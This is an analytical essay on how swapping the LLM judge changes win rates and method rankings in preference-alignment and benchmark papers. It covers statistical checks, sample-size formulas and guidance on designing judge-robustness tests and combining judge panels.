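| Ordinary DPO | 7B | 21.6/61.4/17.0 | 21.6% | 52.3% | 56.0% | +4.6 |
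| Ordinary DPO | 32B | 26.6/55.0/18.4 | 26.6% | 54.1% | 59.1% | +8.2 |
| MeZO | 7B | 25.0/39.8/35.2 | 25.0% | 44.9% | 41.5% | −10.2 |
| MeZO | 32B | 25.8/36.8/37.4 | 25.8% | 44.2% | 40.8% | −11.6 |

The judge appears to affect different parts of the ranking depending on which summary measure is used. By raw win rate, CA-ZODPO is first under both judges, while ordinary DPO is last under the 7B judge and second under the 32B judge. By the other three measures, MeZO is last under both judges, while CA-ZODPO is first under the 7B judge and ordinary DPO is first under the 32B judge.

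The raw ranking changed mostly because of ties. Under the 7B judge, ordinary DPO had fewer raw wins than MeZO, even though MeZO lost to the SFT model far more often than it won. The 32B judge recorded 6.4 points fewer ties and 5.0 points more wins for ordinary DPO, which put ordinary DPO just ahead of MeZO.

The swap at the top needs a comparison with sampling error. With W and L written as proportions and *n* prompts, the standard error of a net margin is:

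standard error = √[(W + L − (W − L)²) / *n*]

For CA-ZODPO under the 32B judge, this gives √[(0.632 − 0.0036)/500], or 3.5 points. The figure for MeZO is about the same. The figure for ordinary DPO is lower, at 2.8 points under the 7B judge and 3.0 under the 32B judge, because more of its verdicts are ties.

The gaps between CA-ZODPO and ordinary DPO (3.2 points in one direction and 2.2 in the other) are too small to show which is ahead. If the two methods' results were independent, each gap would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. The true figure is probably smaller because the methods share prompts and SFT answers. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be a little over 3 points.

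MeZO's deficit, by contrast, is about three standard errors under both judges.

Significance tests on each row could overstate how much the judges disagree about which method works. At the usual 5% threshold, CA-ZODPO beats the SFT model under the 7B judge (2.3 standard errors) but not under the 32B judge (1.7), while ordinary DPO beats it under the 32B judge (2.8) but not under the 7B judge (1.7). The margins moved by only 1.8 and 3.6 points, but they happened to cross the threshold in opposite directions.

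### The direct comparisons

Huang and Galatolo also had both judges compare the three trained models with one another. These rows avoid the detour through the SFT model.

| Comparison | 7B judge | Net margin | 32B judge | Net margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA-ZODPO against ordinary DPO | 31.6/41.2/27.2 | +4.4 | 34.2/32.8/33.0 | +1.2 |
| CA-ZODPO against MeZO | 36.0/38.2/25.8 | +10.2 | 40.8/32.0/27.2 | +13.6 |
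| Ordinary DPO against MeZO | 34.2/42.2/23.6 | +10.6 | 39.0/37.6/23.4 | +15.6 |

Here both judges rank CA-ZODPO first, ordinary DPO second and MeZO last. Both leads over MeZO are at least 2.9 standard errors. CA-ZODPO's lead over ordinary DPO is 1.3 standard errors under the 7B judge and 0.3 under the 32B judge, so neither judge shows a clear difference between them. Huang and Galatolo call CA-ZODPO competitive with ordinary DPO, which is fair if "competitive" means no clear difference. The 95% confidence interval for the difference under the 32B judge runs from −6.0 to +8.4 points, so CA-ZODPO could still be several points worse.

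The judge's effect may also depend on the alignment method. Ordinary DPO did better under the larger judge against all three opponents, by 3.6 points against the SFT model, 3.2 against CA-ZODPO and 5.0 against MeZO. The larger judge may detect small improvements that the smaller one scores as ties. But the same DPO answers appear in all three comparisons, so a few unusual answers could have moved all three figures together.

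### What "the same overall pattern" supports

Huang and Galatolo describe the two judges as showing "the same overall pattern", by which they mean that MeZO loses to the SFT model and to ordinary DPO, while CA-ZODPO does better than MeZO and comes closer to ordinary DPO. These results hold under both judges, but the judges differ on how CA-ZODPO and ordinary DPO rank by their margins against the SFT model.

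CA-ZODPO's new idea is to use the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. To test it, Huang and Galatolo also trained a plain version that restricts the search without using that difference. The full version beat the plain one 35.4% to 31.8%, a margin of 3.6 points, or about one standard error. They report only the 32B judge for this comparison, the one that most needed a second judge. The evidence that the new idea helps is therefore weaker than the evidence that MeZO does badly, which the appendix checks with a second judge.

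Both judges and the model under test are Qwen2.5 models, so swapping one judge for the other can't reveal a shared preference for Qwen answers. Most of the effect of any such preference should cancel out, though, because all the competing models started from the same Qwen model. The training labels came from a public collection of human preferences, not from the judges.

The check also held the answers and the judge prompt fixed, which is the right way to isolate the judge but leaves out other sources of variation. A second training run of CA-ZODPO might differ from the first by several points, and comparing two judges on answers from only one run would not reveal this.

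### SimPO's models under a later judge

Sometimes one team publishes its trained models and another team later scores them with a different judge. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) introduced a DPO variant that needs no frozen copy of the starting model. It trains the model to give the preferred answer a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, by a set margin. They compared SimPO with DPO and several other DPO variants, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and released the models.

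In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the released models as baselines for their own method and chose GPT-4.1 as the judge to save money. Both teams ran the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 Turbo as the reference model. The table shows some of the length-controlled (LC) and uncorrected win rates.

| Starting model and method | LC, 2024 | LC, 2026 | Uncorrected, 2024 | Uncorrected, 2026 |
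|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Base, SFT only | 6.2% | 3.73% | 4.6% | 10.19% |
| Llama 3 Base, KTO | 14.2% | 4.27% | 12.4% | 3.98% |
| Llama 3 Base, DPO | 18.2% | 9.37% | 15.5% | 16.77% |
| Llama 3 Base, SimPO | 22.0% | 6.77% | 20.3% | 14.04% |
| Mistral Base, DPO | 15.1% | 5.14% | 12.5% | 4.72% |
| Mistral Base, SimPO | 21.5% | 4.30% | 20.8% | 5.47% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, DPO | 40.3% | 19.53% | 37.9% | 20.25% |
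| Llama 3 Instruct, SimPO | 44.7% | 24.68% | 40.5% | 22.73% |

KTO is a variant that learns from unpaired answers marked good or bad. Every length-controlled figure in the table fell, in one case to a fifth of its previous value.

The order also changed in some settings. By the length-controlled win rate, SimPO had led DPO by 3.8 points on Llama 3 Base and 6.4 on Mistral Base, but in the rescoring it trailed by 2.6 and 0.8. On Llama 3 Instruct, its lead grew from 4.4 points to 5.2. Across the nine models that both papers list for each base, Kendall's tau between the old and new length-controlled rankings is 0.72 for Llama 3 Base and 0.39 for Mistral Base.

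Results for Llama 3 Base are similar on Arena-Hard, a second benchmark. Meng and colleagues reported win rates of 23.4% for SimPO and 15.9% for DPO. Pang and colleagues reported two win rates for each model, and SimPO was 0.2 percentage points behind DPO on one and 1.3 points ahead on the other. On Mistral Base, SimPO stayed ahead on both.

Sampling error alone probably does not explain the largest change. On Llama 3 Base, SimPO's uncorrected lead over DPO went from +4.8 points to −2.7, a shift of 7.5. If all four win rates were independent, the standard error of that shift would be about 2.6 points. DPO's new lead is less certain, at about 1.5 standard errors. Pang and colleagues also report SimPO's uncorrected win rate as 14.04% in one table and 13.17% in another, so their figures are uncertain by about a point even without a change of judge.

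### What else changed

The difference may not be due to GPT-4.1 alone, because Pang and colleagues used the released models to generate new answers. Meng and colleagues had sampled their AlpacaEval answers at a temperature of 0.9 for the Llama models and 0.7 for Mistral Base, and other settings would give different answers. Some versions of the software that prepares the prompt also add a second start marker for these Llama models, which can change their scores.

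The answers seem to have differed, because the length correction raised the Llama SFT model's win rate from 4.6% to 6.2% in 2024 but lowered it from 10.19% to 3.73% in 2026. The correction normally lowers the score of a model that writes more than the reference model and raises the score of one that writes less, so the simplest explanation is that the SFT model's new answers were much longer. A judge that treated length differently could also have reversed the correction's effect, but the correction still slightly raised the KTO model's rate under the same judge.

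The scoring may have changed as well. Pang and colleagues' uncorrected win rates all correspond to whole numbers of wins out of 805, such as 135 for DPO and 113 for SimPO on Llama 3 Base, so each verdict probably counted as a full win or a full loss. AlpacaEval 2 by default gives partial credit for uncertain verdicts. If Meng and colleagues used that default, it would have pulled their low win rates up towards 50%. A more accurate judge would also produce lower win rates for weak models, since random errors pull win rates towards 50%.

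Self-preference does not explain why most of the tested models' scores fell when the judge was replaced. In 2024 GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the reference model, so any preference for its own answers would have lowered the tested models' scores, and replacing the judge should then have raised them.

The rescoring is good evidence that SimPO's published lead over DPO does not hold in every later evaluation of the same models. It gives little indication of how much of the change came from the judge. Scoring the original answers again with GPT-4.1 would have isolated the judge's effect.

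The 2024 paper contains a cleaner comparison of judges, in two neighbouring columns of its main results. Meng and colleagues had both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo score every model out of ten on the 80 MT-Bench questions. SimPO had the highest or joint highest score in all four training set-ups with GPT-4 Turbo, but did not have the highest score in any of them with GPT-4. On Mistral Instruct, for example, GPT-4 Turbo put SimPO first with 6.6, while GPT-4 gave it 7.6 and two other methods 7.8.

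These gaps are tiny, and Meng and colleagues warn that small differences on MT-Bench may be random. Still, GPT-4 Turbo also judged both pairwise benchmarks on which they based their main claim. Human votes on Chatbot Arena ranked a Gemma model trained with SimPO 25th, while the model it started from ranked 36th. This is some outside evidence that SimPO training helps, but the votes did not compare it with DPO on the same model.

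### A rank correlation that its own table does not reproduce

Benchmark papers have a stronger reason to check the judge, because other researchers will rely on their rankings. *LaoBench*, a Lao-language benchmark, includes 500 open-ended prompts and compares each model's answers with GPT-5-High's. The main results average the win rates from two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. The appendix reports a Spearman's rho of 0.83 and a Kendall's tau of 0.71 between the judges, which would normally count as good agreement.

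The same appendix lists both judges' win rates for 12 models, including GPT-5-High. Ranking the models by each judge's win rates gives a rho of 0.00 and a tau of 0.03 between the two rankings. The rankings agree on the order of 34 pairs of models and disagree on 32. Leaving out GPT-5-High, whose score is close to 50% by construction, makes almost no difference. The published correlations may come from a different calculation, such as one on individual prompts, but the paper does not describe one.

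| Model | Win rate, Gemini judge | Rank | Win rate, Qwen judge | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.22% | 1 | 48.85% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.96% | 2 | 47.64% | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.50% | 3 | 50.08% | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025 version) | 45.53% | 10 | 51.75% | 2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 45.16% | 11 | 52.80% | 1 |

Each judge ranked its own answers first. The researchers had planned to avoid having a judge evaluate its own answers "whenever applicable", but the list and the averages include both self-judged results.

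Some of the disagreement is noise, because all 12 models lie within ten points of one another and most confidence intervals extend two or three points on each side. The largest differences are too big to be noise. For Qwen3-Max, the 95% interval is 43.2% to 47.2% under the Gemini judge and 49.9% to 55.7% when Qwen3-Max is the judge. It therefore loses to GPT-5-High under the Gemini judge but is level or slightly ahead under its own judgment.

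Qwen3-Max gave four of the six Qwen models higher win rates than Gemini did, but gave the other two lower ones, including the version of Qwen3-Plus that reasons before answering. Without a third judge, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from Qwen3-Max overrating Qwen models and how much from Gemini underrating them.

*LaoBench* also had Lao speakers judge 50 prompts, and they agreed with the model judges 84% of the time. With so few prompts, the true rate could be from about 74% to 94%. Even at 94%, the model judges could put models a few points apart in the wrong order. Averaging the two judges' results does not solve the problem either. It puts Qwen3-Max fifth, at 49.0%, although neither judge ranked it fifth.

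### A ranking that survived the swap

*WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more reassuring check. Seventeen models each built web applications for 369 user requests. An AI agent explored each application, and a judge then scored its appearance, ease of use and how well it met the request. Liu and colleagues replaced the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, with the cheaper Gemini 3.7 Flash and kept everything else fixed. Because each application was scored on its own, the check is more relevant to the ranking of models than to win rates.

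The average score for ease of use rose from 60.1 to 75.7 out of 100, and the gap between the best- and worst-looking models' scores widened from 26.8 points to 44.2. But the overall ranking barely changed, with 130 of the 136 pairs of models keeping their order (tau = 0.91).

Four of the six reversals are among the 16 pairs of neighbours in the original ranking, so a quarter of neighbouring pairs changed places, compared with only two of the other 120 pairs. Overall scores ran from 1.3 standard deviations above the average model to 1.4 below it, and the top eight models were well clear of the rest. A paper that compares three variants of one model has only neighbours to rank, so the reversal rate of one in four is a better guide for it than the 130 out of 136 pairs that kept their order. That rate is still a rough guide because it is based on only 16 pairs.

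Liu and colleagues also compared their automatic scores with people's choices in 197 pairs of applications and found 85.3% agreement overall. For the 65 pairs with the closest scores, agreement fell to 73.8%.

Switching the judge from Claude Opus 4.8 to a Gemini model was also a fair test of whether a judge's scores favor its own model family, because none of the 17 models being scored was a Gemini model. Two of the three Claude models did slightly better under the Gemini judge, relative to the other models, so there is no sign that Claude Opus 4.8 had inflated the scores of Claude models.

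### The judge's other jobs

A judge model can influence an evaluation before it gives any verdict. In *WebCraftBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 was one of two judges, but it also explored the applications and helped write the checklists of requirements, which human experts reviewed. Gemini, the other judge, used the same checklists to score the evidence Claude had gathered. If Claude tended to explore some models' applications more thoroughly, this would have affected both judges' scores.

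*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether assistants act on needs that a user has only implied, has the same problem. GPT-5.4 plans each conversation, writes the marking criteria and marks the answers. GPT-5.5 leads the hardest category, in which the assistant must add something useful after the user has said that the task is finished. It passes 37.2% of the time, and 14 of the 16 models pass less than 20% of the time. Harfi and colleagues also swap in a judge from another model family. This can show whether GPT-5.4 marks GPT-5.5 generously, but the criteria would also have to be replaced to show whether GPT-5.4 wrote ones that suit how GPT-5.5 tends to answer.

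Harfi and colleagues did vary one earlier stage, the choice of model to play the assistant when creating the conversations. They had used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they recreated 20 of the plans with GPT-5.5. The overall rankings before and after had a Spearman's rho of 0.80. They describe the rankings as preserved, but many models could still change places with a rho of 0.80.

Preference-alignment studies share a weakness when they use the same model to label the training data, filter the test prompts and judge the answers. Changing only the judge doesn't remove that model's influence on the training labels or the selection of test prompts.

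### Agreement on one measure or on single prompts

A check on one measure does not necessarily cover another measure in the same paper. *Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use images, voice clips and text about a person to answer questions. One of its measures counts correct answers when the information is available. Another also rewards a model for declining to answer when the person is missing from the material. After reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 9.2 points on the first measure and lost 2.5 on the second. Confirming the gain with a second judge would not have shown whether training had helped overall. Similarly, a stable win rate for helpfulness is not evidence that the win rate for harmlessness is stable.

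Agreement on single prompts, such as the tau of 0.48 between two judges in *Alignment Tampering*, also does not establish how the methods rank. The judges' disagreements may favor some methods over others, so a reader needs each judge's win rates as well.

### What the appendix leaves out

Readers usually see only the judges that the researchers chose to report. This matters because judges given the same answers tend to agree on a winner even when the methods are equally good, since they all tend to favor a method whose sampled answers happen to be better than its usual ones.

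Suppose methods A and B are equally good, and any two judges' measured leads have a correlation of 0.5 because the judges share the same prompts and answers. If the first judge puts A ahead, a second will agree two times out of three. If the researchers try three judges besides the first, at least one will agree with it 90% of the time, so a team that reports only a judge that agreed can nearly always show a successful check. All three will agree 40% of the time, so even a unanimous panel is weak evidence that a small lead is real, unless the lead is large compared with its sampling error.

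Huang and Galatolo's appendix shows no sign of such selection, since it prints all six main comparisons for both judges, including the unfavourable ones. Most papers don't give readers enough information to tell whether it occurred. Han and Kim preregistered thresholds for their check, but neither Huang and Galatolo nor Liu and colleagues say what result would have counted as a failure. Without such a criterion, phrases like "same overall pattern" and "rankings remain stable" can describe a range of outcomes.

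A weak competitor can also make agreement between judges look better than it is. Two of the three direct comparisons between Huang and Galatolo's trained models involve MeZO, the weak competitor, and the third was inconclusive with both judges.

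## How to design an evaluator check and read its result

A judge check is most convincing when the researchers decide in advance what result would count against their claim. They can then choose judges, prompts and an analysis that could detect that result. The steps here assume a typical study, in which researchers train the same base model with several methods and judges compare the resulting models' answers to a few hundred prompts.

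### State the claim and what would refute it

A win rate can support a claim about a level, a sign or an order, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Figure to compare across judges | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Level: "A wins 55% of comparisons" | A's half-tie win rate | The judges differ by more than a stated amount, such as 3 points |
| Sign: "A beats B" | Net margin when A and B meet directly | The average lead is not significant, or a judge significantly favours B |
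| Order: "A, then B, then C" | Net margin for every pair | A judge significantly reverses any pair |

Judges rarely agree on levels, so a paper that reports one should name the judge beside it.

Many papers claim only that a new method is "competitive" with an established one. To test this, researchers must decide how much worse the new method could be and still count as competitive. Suppose the limit is 5 points of net margin. In Huang and Galatolo's direct comparison of CA-ZODPO with ordinary DPO, both judges put CA-ZODPO slightly ahead, but only the 7B judge's result supports the claim. Its 95% interval is −2.3 to +11.1 points, which rules out a deficit of 5 points. The 32B judge's interval is −6.0 to +8.4, which does not rule it out.

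The table's criterion for a sign claim tests the average lead and checks for significant reversals, because requiring a significant lead under every judge would be too strict. If each of six judges has an 80% chance of detecting a real lead, all six will detect it only 26% of the time if their results are independent. The figure rises towards 80% as their results become more correlated.

Researchers should save the plan, including the tie rule and the program that reads the verdicts, before the main data come in. Han and Kim did so in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, but later dropped a judge and changed the majority vote so that ties and missing verdicts counted as abstentions. Zhang and Yang froze their plan in six stages and recorded seventeen amendments. Freezing the plan lets readers see later changes and judge whether they could have affected the result.

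### Freeze the answers and the judge prompt

Every judge should read the same saved answers, unlike in the rescoring of SimPO's models, where new answers obscured the judge's effect.

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores vary between a model's answers to the same question. Five models answered the 80 MT-Bench questions ten times each, and the same five models scored every answer out of ten. The variance between repeated answers to one question was 0.27 for Qwen 2.5 7B and close to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Preference-alignment studies often train small models like Qwen 2.5 7B, so they have more reason to sample several answers per prompt. They should also repeat the training with another random seed if their budget allows.

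The judge prompt, sampling settings and reasoning setting should also stay the same across judges as far as the models allow, and the paper should give each judge's exact version. A second judge prompt is worth testing, but in a separate experiment with the judge held fixed.

### Vary family and size separately

Testing with three judge families and two sizes from each can separate the two effects. Suppose method A was trained on labels from one of the families, and sampling error is negligible. The table shows A's lead over B in points of net margin.

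| Judge family | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same family as the base model | +2 | +4 |
| Family that supplied A's training labels | +7 | +9 |
| Unrelated family | −1 | +1 |

Win rates are two points higher with the larger judge in every family, and eight points higher with judges from the family that supplied the labels than with judges from the unrelated family. A team that used only the small unrelated judge and the large judge from the label supplier's family would find a ten-point difference but couldn't tell how much came from size and how much from family.

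Han and Kim used part of this design. They compared providers using only low-cost models and compared sizes using only Claude models, so they could not tell whether size had the same effect in other families. Awuni and colleagues used two sizes from each of four families, but "small" ranged from 7 to 9 billion parameters and "large" from 27 to 72 billion, so such labels are comparable only within a family.

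At least one judge family should have no connection with the tested models or their training signal. Researchers need to look for connections through the base model, the reference model, the source of the preference labels, any reward model and any model that filtered the prompts. The connection that matters most is a judge having written some of the answers, because judges tend to prefer their own responses. Even judges from unrelated developers can share preferences.

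In the full design, three trained methods and their SFT starting model form six pairs, so 500 prompts, two answer orders and six judges require 36,000 judge calls. Testing only the pairs named in the claim reduces the number of calls without weakening the test.

### Run a pilot and fix the scoring rules

A short pilot can catch a judge that cannot do the task. Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge on a fixed set of examples from the same field before it scores anything important. The pilot and the main result should use separate prompts. Han and Kim used 1,000 of their 5,000 battles to check their pipeline and based their findings only on the other 4,000.

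A team also needs to set its rules for excluding judges before it sees the results, because removing a judge after seeing which method it favours can produce almost any degree of agreement. Awuni and colleagues removed Falcon under criteria set in advance, so its removal does not raise this concern.

Each judge should see every pair in both orders, and the researchers should decide beforehand how to combine the two verdicts and how to handle refusals and unreadable outputs. Han and Kim treated a comparison as missing if either order produced a refusal or an unreadable output. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 76 of 10,000 requests and Sonnet 5.5 refused 39, while the other three judges refused none. These refusals are too few to affect their results, but a test of harmlessness could produce many more, perhaps mostly on one method's answers.

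An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows why an evaluator check should count unreadable verdicts. Two judges gave first-round verdicts on each pair of answers, then debated for up to three more rounds. When Qwen3-1.7B debated the stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy was 31.7 percentage points higher at the end than after the first round. But the program had recorded every unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A without tracking how many there were, so the researchers could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate. They recommend reporting the number of readable verdicts and the rule for handling unreadable ones, along with the results of swapping the answers and of padding one answer with harmless text. The padding test is especially useful when one alignment method produces longer answers than another.

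### Label a small human sample

Human labels are the only part of the check that can reveal a bias common to all the judges. The labeled pairs should come from a random sample of the test prompts, and the annotators should not know which method wrote which answer. At least two people should label each pair, because how often they disagree shows how clear the differences between answers are. In Awuni and colleagues' study, the two annotators disagreed on a third of pairs, and the model judges matched their shared labels 57.1% of the time. Always choosing the most common label would have matched 42.1% of the time.

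A small sample can detect only a large bias. A study can score each verdict as +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. If people and the judge each pick a winner on 60% of prompts, and their scores correlate at 0.5, the difference between their net margins has a standard error of 5.5 points with 200 labels. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of about 15 points. It would need almost 1,900 labels to have the same chance of detecting a bias of 5 points.

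When two judges disagree about which method is better, researchers can use human labels more efficiently by collecting them on a random sample of the prompts where the judges' verdicts differ. The difference between the judges' margins comes entirely from those prompts, so the labels show which judge is closer to people. Estimating either judge's overall bias still requires labels on a sample from all the prompts.

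### Analyse the methods and the judges together

The basic result is the number of wins, ties and losses for each judge and pair of methods. The paper should also give the share of pairs on which the judge's two verdicts agreed, and the number of unreadable or refused outputs for each method. Readers can then calculate whichever summary they prefer and see whether ties or missing verdicts affected it.

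Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole prompts. The program draws 500 prompts at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and keeps every judge's verdicts on all methods for each prompt drawn. It then recalculates the leads and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling individual verdicts would make the interval too narrow, because it would treat six judgments of the same two answers as independent.

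If the prompts come in groups, such as several versions of one question, the program should resample whole groups. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) shows the effect of grouping on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with over 12,000 questions. Four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were too small for the test to detect reliably, and the number rose to six after allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject.

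The test of judge-method interaction asks whether the lead of one method over another changes with the judge:

interaction = (A's margin − B's margin under judge 1) − (A's margin − B's margin under judge 2)

Both margins are measured against the same reference model. In Huang and Galatolo's results, the gap between CA-ZODPO and ordinary DPO goes from +3.2 to −2.2 points when the evaluator changes, an interaction of 5.4 points. If each gap has a standard error of 3.2 points and the two have a correlation of 0.5, the interaction also has a standard error of 3.2 points. It is then 1.7 standard errors from zero, which is suggestive but could easily be chance.

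With the individual verdicts, researchers can run a more exact test. They calculate the interaction for each prompt, reverse its sign on a random half or so of the prompts, and take the average. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large an interaction would arise by chance alone. Comparing several judges and methods involves many such tests, so researchers should choose one main comparison beforehand and apply Holm's correction to the others.

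A significant interaction does not always mean that a judge favours a method, because a noisier judge also shrinks the lead. A clear reversal of the lead is much stronger evidence of bias than a change in its size.

### How many prompts the check needs

For two nearly equal methods, the standard error of the net margin is approximately the square root of the non-tied share divided by the number of prompts. If 60% of verdicts are not ties, that gives:

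√(0.60/500) = 3.5 points, and √(0.60/805) = 2.7 points

The 95% intervals are ±6.8 points with 500 prompts and ±5.4 points with 805. A lead therefore has to be about that large to be significant, and larger for a study to be likely to detect it.

Kotawala gives the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold:

prompts needed = (2.80 × σ/δ)²

Here δ is the true difference and σ is the standard deviation of the difference on a single prompt. The 2.80 is 1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% chance. In a direct comparison with 60% non-tied verdicts, σ is about √0.60, or 0.77.

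| True net margin | Half-tie win rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 55% | 471 |
| 5 points | 52.5% | 1,884 |
| 3 points | 51.5% | 5,233 |
| 2 points | 51% | 11,773 |

A study with 500 prompts can reliably detect a margin of about 10 points, and one with 805 prompts can detect a margin of about 8. Many differences between variants of one method are smaller than that.

A judge that ties more often needs more prompts to detect the same preference. If two judges have the same decisive win rate, but one picks a winner on 30% of prompts and the other on 60%, the first needs twice as many prompts.

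The same arithmetic applies to differences between judges. If two judges compare A and B directly and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their margins has the same standard error as either margin. With 500 prompts, a check would miss a 5-point difference between the margins about 70% of the time. A small check that finds "no significant effect of the judge" is therefore weak evidence that the judge has no effect, and the paper should report the confidence interval for that difference.

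Researchers commonly make two mistakes when calculating sample sizes. The first is to ignore that both methods answered the same prompts, which makes the sample larger than necessary. On 40 pairs from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that a formula for independent samples typically gave 2.15 times as many questions as needed. The second is to correct such a formula wrongly and end up with too few questions. Some calculators return the size of each of two independent groups, and multiplying that by one minus the correlation gives only half the number needed. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 questions instead of 1,028.

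The target difference should be one that would matter in practice, not the one already observed. For the observed margins between CA-ZODPO and ordinary DPO, the formula gives about 2,400 prompts under the 7B judge (a 4.4-point margin) and 36,600 under the 32B judge (1.2 points). These prompt counts differ so much because the observed margins are mostly noise.

Adding prompts does not reduce the variance that comes from the choice of judge. In the MT-Bench scores that Zhu and colleagues analysed, differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's average score when one judge scored one answer per question. For the Qwen model, doubling the number of questions would have cut the total variance by only about 2%. Part of the judge variance comes from how strict each judge is overall, which cancels out when the same judge compares several methods, but the rest can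 change how the methods rank.

### Whether to combine the judges

A team with six judges will be tempted to merge them into one result. Researchers disagree about how much this helps.

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made the original case for using a panel of evaluators. It replaced GPT-4 with three cheaper models from different developers, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, the panel's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.78 with the human ranking, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4 and 0.73 for the best panel member. The panel cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4. It also agreed with people more than GPT-4 did on three question-answering datasets, though Haiku alone did better than the panel on one of them. Part of GPT-4's weakness came from its instructions, since telling it not to overthink raised its agreement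 with people (kappa) from 0.63 to 0.73 on one dataset, where the panel scored 0.76.

The argument for panels depends on the assumption that different models make different mistakes, so that a majority can outvote each mistake. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine judges from seven model families. In three tests, the judges classified how sentences relate or chose between explanations, and the majority answer from 100 people counted as correct. In the fourth, RewardBench, they chose the better of two answers.

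| Test | Best single judge | Panel of nine | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The panel fell far short of the prediction because its members often made the same mistakes. Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

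Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On MNLI, φ was 0.391, so nine judges gave 2.18 effective votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would give fewer than 2.6 effective votes.

Choosing one judge from each family lowered the number of effective votes to 1.93. On MNLI, the two most similar judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. Kohli's comparison is somewhat unfair to panels, because a researcher without the right answers would not know which single judge was best. The three classification tests also deliberately included many items that people disagree about.

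Repeated votes from one model add even less. Yang and colleagues took one, three and five votes from Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar and got accuracies of 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2%. The error correlations for their Qwen judges were at least 0.94, so five votes give about as much information as 1.05 independent votes. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their judges' errors were independent.

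The choice of panel members seems to matter more than their number. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that even 32 judges gave only about two effective votes on the same kinds of classification task. They then replaced at most two members in panels of the five or seven most accurate judges, which raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The new members ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy, and the judges they replaced ranked in the top six. Finding these replacements required human labels, so a team without labels could not repeat the procedure directly.

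These findings are about verdicts on single items, and many shared mistakes cancel out in a win rate. But a panel's win rate is skewed when its members share a bias toward one method. A panel can also do worse than a good judge alone, as the five-judge majority did in Han and Kim's study.

If a team wants one combined figure, rotating judges is an inexpensive way to get it. Zhu and colleagues assign judges to answers in turn, so that every judge scores an equal share and their differences in strictness cancel. They compared this with other ways of using five judge calls per MT-Bench question.

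| Allocation | Kendall's tau with the full panel | Different top model from the full panel |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 0.66 | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 0.92 | 33% |
| All five judges on one answer | 0.94 | 27% |
| Rotation | 0.96 | 20% |

The table compares each allocation with the panel's own ranking, so it measures agreement with the panel, not how often the allocation is right. Rotation is also poorly suited to comparing judges. With 500 prompts and six judges, each judge would see about 83 prompts, and its net margin would have a standard error of 8.5 points.

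### Weighting judges by estimated reliability

A panel can also give some judges more weight than others. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate the weights without human labels. They add one parameter per judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(judge *k* prefers *i* to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ*ₖ*(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*)))

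Each tested model has a score *s*, and γ*ₖ* describes how sharply judge *k* distinguishes between models. If two models' scores differ by 0.5, a judge with γ = 3 prefers the stronger one 82% of the time, while a judge with γ = 0.05 prefers it 51% of the time. The program finds the scores and judge parameters that together best fit all the verdicts. Judges whose verdicts are nearly random then have little influence on the ranking.

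In a test on Chatbot Arena data with 10 judges and 20 models, weighting raised the Spearman correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996 and moved GPT-4 from third place to first. The method also gives more realistic confidence intervals. In simulations where judges differed in reliability, the unweighted model's intervals narrowed around a biased estimate as the data grew, so they missed the true scores more often.

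In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) developed a similar model that uses the probability a judge assigns to each answer instead of a plain verdict. It outperformed simple averaging on datasets of summaries and other generated text. The judges it rated as reliable were also less likely to violate transitivity. Transitivity is a useful sign of consistency, but a judge that always chose the longer answer would also satisfy it.

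Weighting judges by accuracy barely improved Kohli's panel, probably because its nine judges had similar error rates, between 28% and 36% on MNLI. Xu and colleagues' judges ranged from excellent to nearly random, so weighting had much more to correct. Weighting can reduce a poor judge's influence but cannot remove a mistake that most of the panel shares.

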